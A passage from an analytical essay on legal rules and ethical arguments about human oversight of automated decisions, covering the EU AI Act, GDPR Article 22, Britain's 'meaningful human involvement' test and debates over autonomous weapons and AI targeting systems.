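The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their purpose. It classes many uses in policing, migration and credit scoring as *high-risk* and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for them.

An exception applies if a system does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's explanatory recitals define this as having no impact on the substance of a decision. Material influence is a much lower threshold than Article 22's. A score that changes the outcome in one case in 20 would materially influence those decisions without making them solely automated. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks.

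The Act treats a system in a listed high-risk area as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which closes most of the loophole in the last category. Without this rule, that category could revive the argument that SCHUFA lost, because almost any score can be called preparation for someone else's decision. The centre's risk score could not use the exception, and a European version of ICE's ELITE probably could not either. Turning documents into structured address data is a narrow procedural task, and the recitals use it as an example. But ELITE's confidence score also predicts where a person lives, and European law counts predictions about someone's location as profiling.

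Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

*Face recognition.* When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by comparing a face on video with a database, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border and immigration authorities, which are the authorities most likely to arrest someone because of a match. The Act also prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face match. The word "solely" again weakens the rule. In Robert Williams's case, police could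 have replied that they also had a line-up, although the line-up was built from the match.

*Predicting crime.* The Act bans AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Here "solely" describes the evidence, not the machine's role. This makes the ban harder to evade, because an officer who reads the same profile adds no facts. The analysis centre might stay within the law because its suspects are already under investigation for particular offences, but a program that searched the whole population for future offenders would not.

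The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR and the police directive don't cover a country's defence activities. If a European army scored a population to find militants, as Israeli officers say Lavender did, none of these rules would require it to review any of the names. A European police force that used the same method to find gang members would probably be breaking the ban on predicting crime. According to the Act's recitals, military software comes under the Act once police use it for law enforcement.

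### Later dates and a proposal to loosen Article 22

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU adopted an amendment to the AI Act on 29 June 2026 as part of a package meant to simplify its digital rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported the new dates for high-risk systems.

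| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on adverse police decisions based solely on a live face match | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as policing and credit scoring, including oversight and the two-person check | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

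Until December 2027, a police force can lawfully act on a search of stored images without the second check, unless national law requires it. Article 22 and the police directive still apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The proposal would, for example, allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Supporters see this as a clarification, since a person could make almost any decision given enough time.

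The member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop them. The governments settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the Society for Computers & Law both describe the position's main changes to the GDPR without listing any to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position when White wrote, so the article was still unchanged, but negotiators could still change it.

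### Does a token reviewer defeat the rule?

The obvious objection to a rule about "solely" automated decisions is that an agency can easily avoid it by hiring someone to click through the machine's output. The affected person may then be worse off than under an openly automated system, because they lose the right to contest the decision and to learn how the software works. Green's complaint that oversight rules can legitimise bad algorithms is especially relevant here.

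In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

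The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber in April 2023. The company had deactivated drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud, and said that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications they had, and they had not spoken with the drivers. The regulators' answer is useful in practice because a company that relies on human review can be made to prove that the review took place.

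A reviewer's authority and competence are not enough if every reviewer relies on the same outdated record, as reportedly happened with Minab. The regulators' third requirement, that the reviewer consider the relevant data, is therefore the most important. An officer like B., who could approve Lavender's names without looking at the raw intelligence, would not meet it even if he had been free to refuse.

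Enforcement is another weakness. OQ knew that a lender had turned her down and that SCHUFA had supplied the information, but a suspect may never learn that a score existed. In a criminal investigation, police can often delay or withhold the information someone would need to complain, so inspectors would have to look for token review without waiting for a complaint.

### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

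Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The test puts into statute the regulators' position that token review does not count as meaningful involvement. Thames Valley Police, for instance, said that officers had made a visual assessment before arresting Alvi Choudhury. A court applying this definition would want to know whether that assessment could have led them to reject the match.

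The Act now allows most solely automated decisions in Britain, whereas the EU prohibits them with a few exceptions. People must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, which in policing includes biometric data used to identify someone. Police may withhold these safeguards where applying them would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement.

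The British definition applies to whoever takes the decision, so it may not cover a company in SCHUFA's position. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. A credit agency could argue that the bank decides, and that the only question is whether the bank's staff were meaningfully involved. If they weren't, the bank would have to explain a score it may not understand, which is the gap the Court of Justice wanted to close.

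British ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could require a reviewer of a face match to have evidence besides the two photographs, or declare that a trained officer's quick comparison is enough.

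## Ethical arguments for and against the line

British ministers can now specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, but to do that well they need a view of why a human should be involved. A reviewer who is there to catch errors needs time and evidence. If the state owes a suspect a human judgment, the reviewer must also be willing to listen to the suspect. A reviewer who must answer for the result needs the power to change it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about these purposes mainly in connection with autonomous weapons, but most of their arguments also apply to software that only advises.

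### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, made the argument in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. If extended to cover confinement as well as killing, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Killing and confinement are among the gravest things a state can do to a person.
2. Anyone who does something so grave to a person owes them a judgment of their case by someone who understands what a life or a person's liberty is worth.
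3. No machine understands this.
4. So nobody may leave a decision to kill or confine a person to a machine, even one that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

Heyns was concerned about enemy fighters as well as civilians. He thought a human had to decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. He wrote that if it is wrong for machines to decide, no level of technical competence can justify letting them. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life. Wood and colleagues call dignity perhaps the most fundamental objection to autonomous weapons, and note that the objection can also concern the dignity of the people who use them.

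The second premise is the most problematic. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't judge anyone in it individually, and a bomber crew may know little more than a set of coordinates. If armies owe every victim an individual judgment, most shelling and bombing has violated human dignity, with or without computers. A pacifist could accept that conclusion, but Heyns did not go that far. In UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he contrasts autonomous weapons with drones, which still have a human who decides to use lethal force. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, adds that a drone's operator is physically absent from the attack, while the user of an autonomous weapon can be "psychologically" absent too, because they don't decide on the spot whom to attack.

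He therefore seems to need a weaker premise, for example that someone must decide to attack a particular trench or house at about a particular time, knowing roughly who is likely to be there. An artillery commander can meet this condition, but someone who sends a weapon to search a valley for a day cannot. However, someone who sends the same weapon against a single trench for the next five minutes knows about as much as the artillery commander. So the weaker premise is an objection to long, wide searches more than to machine selection as such.

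Heyns wanted deliberation as well as a decision. An officer who glances at a machine's list and approves a name has decided to bomb a particular house that night, which might seem to satisfy the weaker premise. But the Israeli officer B. checked only that a target was a man, which had no bearing on whether the man should die. If dignity requires deliberation, B.'s approvals did not meet that requirement, even though crews dropped the bombs from ordinary aircraft.

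Guyot and Moyes (2026) accept this consequence in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*. Writing for Article 36, a disarmament group, they argue that AI target recommendations and autonomous weapons both threaten a legal system built around "morally engaged human decision-making". They want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are rules for it, and they would let people keep their personal data out of such systems. For anyone who accepts the dignity argument, their position seems more consistent than objecting to autonomous weapons alone.

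Heyns compared killing by machines to trying defendants in their absence, which legal systems tend to avoid. The comparison works better for arrests than for war. Soldiers don't hear an enemy's side before they shoot, but a police officer can listen to a suspect and let them go. An officer's presence doesn't guarantee this, though, as Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno showed.

Heyns also argued that people can do better than the law requires. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who is washing in a river but can choose not to, while a weapon programmed to meet the legal minimum would shoot. Heyns acknowledged that soldiers are also capable of depravity in war, so it matters whether restraint or depravity is more common.

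### The consequentialist argument

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Their argument about machines and lethal force is short.

1. The right arrangement is the one that harms the fewest innocent people.
2. For some tasks, a machine acting alone will harm fewer innocent people than a person would, with or without a machine's advice.
3. For those tasks, the machine should act alone.

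Heyns presented much of the evidence for the second premise himself. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unclear figure from a survival instinct, whereas a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone shoots at it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a weapon within the law of war. If such a weapon complied with the law better than people do, armed forces might even have a duty to use it, much as some human rights groups have said that forces with precision bombs should use them instead of less discriminating ones.

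By 2017 Heyns was calling human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". He thought it fair to compare machines with real soldiers, not with perfect obedience to the law. He suggested a kind of Turing test in which experts would try to tell from the outcomes of attacks whether a person or a machine had chosen the targets. But he would have rejected full autonomy even if machines clearly did better than soldiers and could save many lives.

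The people at risk might disagree with Heyns. A civilian choosing between a 2% risk of wrongful death from human decisions and a 1% risk from machine decisions would have good reason to choose the machine. Under Heyns's view, that civilian would have to accept the higher risk for the sake of a human judgment they would probably never know about. His defenders could reply that few people would abolish criminal trials even if a formula convicted fewer innocent defendants. That is probably true, but some of the reluctance comes from doubt that the formula would work, which is a consequentialist reason for keeping trials.

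The second premise is also an empirical claim, and a low error rate isn't enough to establish it. If people choose 1,000 targets in a year and get 3% wrong, while a machine chooses 5,000 and gets 2% wrong, the machine makes 100 errors and the people make 30.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong targets attacked | 30 | 100 |
| Right targets attacked | 970 | 4,900 |

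The machine is more accurate but attacks more than three times as many wrong targets. A consequentialist would have to ask whether the 3,930 additional correct attacks did enough good, for instance by shortening the war, to outweigh the 70 additional mistakes. Guyot and Moyes write that AI targeting has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh actual harm. The pattern they describe mostly involves software that nominates targets for people to approve, so it can't show that machines acting alone would do worse. But it is a good reason to consider the number of victims as well as the error rate per target.

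The answer may also differ from task to task, as it did in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A consequentialist could therefore favour automatic fire against incoming missiles and careful human review of strikes on houses. The United Nations report lists dangers that accuracy tests would not reveal, including hacking, and political leaders who rely on force because it seems easy. Armed forces have published very little evidence on any of this, so for now the consequentialist argument supports testing machines and reviewers more strongly than it supports removing the reviewers.

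### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Normally the maker or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control its behaviour. If a machine learns and changes its behaviour as it operates, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do, and Matthias thought it unfair to hold them responsible for actions they could not predict.

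The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument has four steps.

1. A way of killing in war is acceptable only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths.
2. People can fairly bear responsibility only for what they could foresee or control.
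3. Programmers and commanders can't foresee or control every choice that a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
4. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The usual reply is that commanders answer for what they deploy. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians has already done something wrong, because the unpredictability was foreseeable. Armed forces also hold commanders responsible for people they don't fully control. *Meaningful Human Command* describes Australian doctrine, which makes responsibility, authority and accountability part of command. Under "mission command", commanders set the aims and limits and trust subordinates to work out how to achieve the aims. The paper proposes that people command machines in a similar way, without controlling each action.

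This reply deals well with reckless commanders. It is less successful when a commander tested an autonomous aircraft thoroughly and used it cautiously, but the aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers anyway. A human pilot who did that would be guilty of a war crime, but perhaps nobody is guilty when the aircraft does it. Ordinary bombs also sometimes fail without anyone being at fault, and few people think this makes them unacceptable. But Sparrow's aircraft has reasons of its own, so its bombing is harder to call an accident. Today's weapons match sensor readings to a profile, and "foreseeable error" describes their mistakes well enough, so the responsibility gap seems narrower for them than for the aircraft Sparrow imagined.

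Existing law may not fully close the remaining gap in responsibility. According to the United Nations report, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. That could be hard to prove if the commander didn't understand the software. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would often have to sue in a foreign country and might not be able to afford it. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage afterwards, and relying more on state responsibility. Assigning responsibility in advance could make it fair to demand compensation from someone, but not to convict them of murder for a death they neither chose nor could have foreseen.

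Decision-support may not avoid the gap, even though a person approves each nomination. B. could say that the army had told him to accept the list, the commanders who set the threshold could say that they never saw the names, and the developers could say that they never chose anyone. These excuses would be much like the commander's in Sparrow's example. B.'s recorded approval doesn't establish that he deserves the blame.

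### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the person who gives the approval. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the operators took much of the blame even though an indicator light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

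Elish's argument assumes that people deserve blame only to the extent that they had control. Automation can take control away from operators while leaving them formally in charge. A rule requiring human approval can then supply someone to blame without making anyone safer. The Patriot's tactical director, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, was close to being in this position.

This doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. A judge in Oregon found that the ICE officer had lied about recognising a passenger, and the officer had full control over what he wrote in his report. One useful way to tell the two situations apart is to ask how other competent people would have done in the same job, with the same time, information and orders, which tests with planted errors can show. If most reviewers working at the same pace miss similar errors, most of the blame belongs to whoever set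 the pace. If they usually catch them, it is reasonable to ask what this reviewer did wrong.

### What counts as deciding

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, neither of which depends on who gives the final approval. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

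By this standard, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was not under meaningful human control, although its crew authorised the shot. Everyone involved wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but neither the battery nor its crew responded to the fact that the Tornado was friendly. The F/A-18 case also raises a problem with tracing, because the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" did not understand what the order would set off. A weapon with nobody in the loop could meet both conditions if its users understood it well and it reliably held fire when they would have wanted it to.

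It is harder to say whose reasons a system should track. If Israeli commanders wanted a longer list, software that produced one when they lowered the threshold was responding to their wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that *moral* reasons include the duty to spare civilians, and that software which can't tell a civil defence worker from a fighter doesn't track that duty. This answer is reasonable, but it makes tracking partly a moral judgment about the operation, which an engineer can't check the way they can check whether a weapon waits for approval.

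Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, sees decisions as spread across a whole organisation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites her view that many people share the work of complying with the law, and that compliance doesn't depend on one person's decision alone. On this account, a pilot who releases a guided bomb above cloud can take part in a well-considered attack without seeing the target, because other people have studied it. Ekelhof also warns that a target can pass a formal identification step based on a single intelligence source that doesn't establish whether attacking it is lawful.

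This is a more accurate picture of how armies work than one person deciding alone, but it is reassuring only if someone in the organisation has examined each important question. At Minab, many people shared the decision, but nobody seems to have checked what the building was.

### What it means for a weapon to "select" a target

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, concludes that target selection is never fully automated, at least with present systems. Under NATO doctrine, selection spans most of the targeting cycle, from political leaders' approval of types of target to a last check that the object in view is the approved one. Armed forces delegate only part of this process even to an autonomous weapon, because people have already chosen the category of target and given the weapon a description of it.

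He divides the legal duty to verify a target in the same way. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives into enemy radars.

| Part of the duty | Who or what performs it with the Harpy |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar signals in its area, using data that people loaded beforehand |
| Assessing its reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon compares each signal with its library |
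| Deciding what is a lawful target | People decide before launch that hostile radars are |
| Confirming the particular target | The weapon |

The last row is the basis of Sari's main conclusion. The law requires attackers to verify the particular person or object they will attack. A Harpy has not yet found a particular radar when someone launches it, so that person can't complete the verification at launch. The ICRC holds that only humans may make legal assessments, and that they must make them before activating an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, which the ICRC doesn't claim. He would instead drop the premise that only humans may make legal assessments. He thinks the law allows armed forces to delegate even all verification to a machine if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit of relying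 on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. People would remain legally responsible, and, other things being equal, they would have to take part in verifying a target if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the machine.

The ICRC could answer that the law requires only what is feasible, and that a user who restricts a weapon to a small area of sea containing only warships may have done everything feasible before launch. Sari would say that this user has verified a category and a place but not a target. His reading fits the wording of the rule better, because the rule refers to "the objectives to be attacked", but the ICRC's reading gives users a stronger incentive to keep the area small and the mission short.

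Sari is more cautious about proportionality. Nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage until the weapon has found its target, and he reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make that judgment. A user could have a person make it at that point, which would slow the attack, or program the weapon to abort the attack if it detects a risk to civilians, which would limit its usefulness.

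The current draft in the Geneva talks describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Some delegations fear that a state could escape this definition by having someone approve the machine's choices without examining them. Sari agrees and proposes a definition based on "select and engage", with "select" covering the whole process of finding and choosing a target. He would also keep the draft's exclusion for weapons whose users determine the specific target. That leaves room for argument over whether someone who approves a target without examining it has determined it.

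### Whether to keep the line

Critics say the line between advising and deciding is misleading because advice can determine the outcome, as B. says Lavender's did and as SCHUFA's credit score did in the EU case. Officials can truthfully tell legislators that a human approves every strike, and legislators may then stop asking questions.

Wood and colleagues worry that software that nominates targets lets people offload the choice of who might live or die. They think autonomous weapons may be less likely to cause this particular problem. A plausible explanation is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows nobody will check its choices later, and so has a reason to set tight limits, while someone who approves a list may assume the careful work has already been done.

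The main reason to keep the line is that requiring a human to act gives someone the chance to refuse. Police in West Fargo saw the same face match as their colleagues in Fargo and declined to seek charges against Angela Lipps. Officials reviewing EU passenger data rejected most of the computer-generated matches they received.

Reviewers' ability to refuse matters even where they are poor at spotting errors. The United Nations report repeats an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Human Rights Watch fears that abusive governments could use autonomous weapons to frighten people out of protesting. A government that needs a thousand people to approve attacks on its own citizens depends on their cooperation, and an officer who approves almost every proposed target in a foreign war with little scrutiny might still refuse to fire on a crowd at home.

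A required act also leaves a record and identifies someone who can be asked to explain it. The record is the weaker reason for requiring the act, because an autonomous weapon can log its sensor data and choices in more detail than a tired officer would. But investigators can ask an officer what they believed and why, and compare the answer with other evidence. Elish's warning applies here, because the officer can also be made to take the blame.

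Requiring human approval can do harm when there is little time. If an air-defence battery is protecting a town from a missile, waiting for approval could kill people in the town, and destroying the missile violates nobody's dignity. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when the target is a person or an occupied building, and in those cases the attacker can usually wait.

Most critics of the line don't want machines to act alone. Guyot and Moyes, for instance, want more human judgment in targeting. Legislators can act on this criticism by requiring human approval without treating it as sufficient. The danger that Green describes would remain, because even a minimum requirement can make a bad system look safe. Officials could reduce that danger by saying exactly what they know, such as "a person approves each strike", which an inspector can check. If they say "humans make the decisions"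 instead, people may assume that someone examined the evidence.
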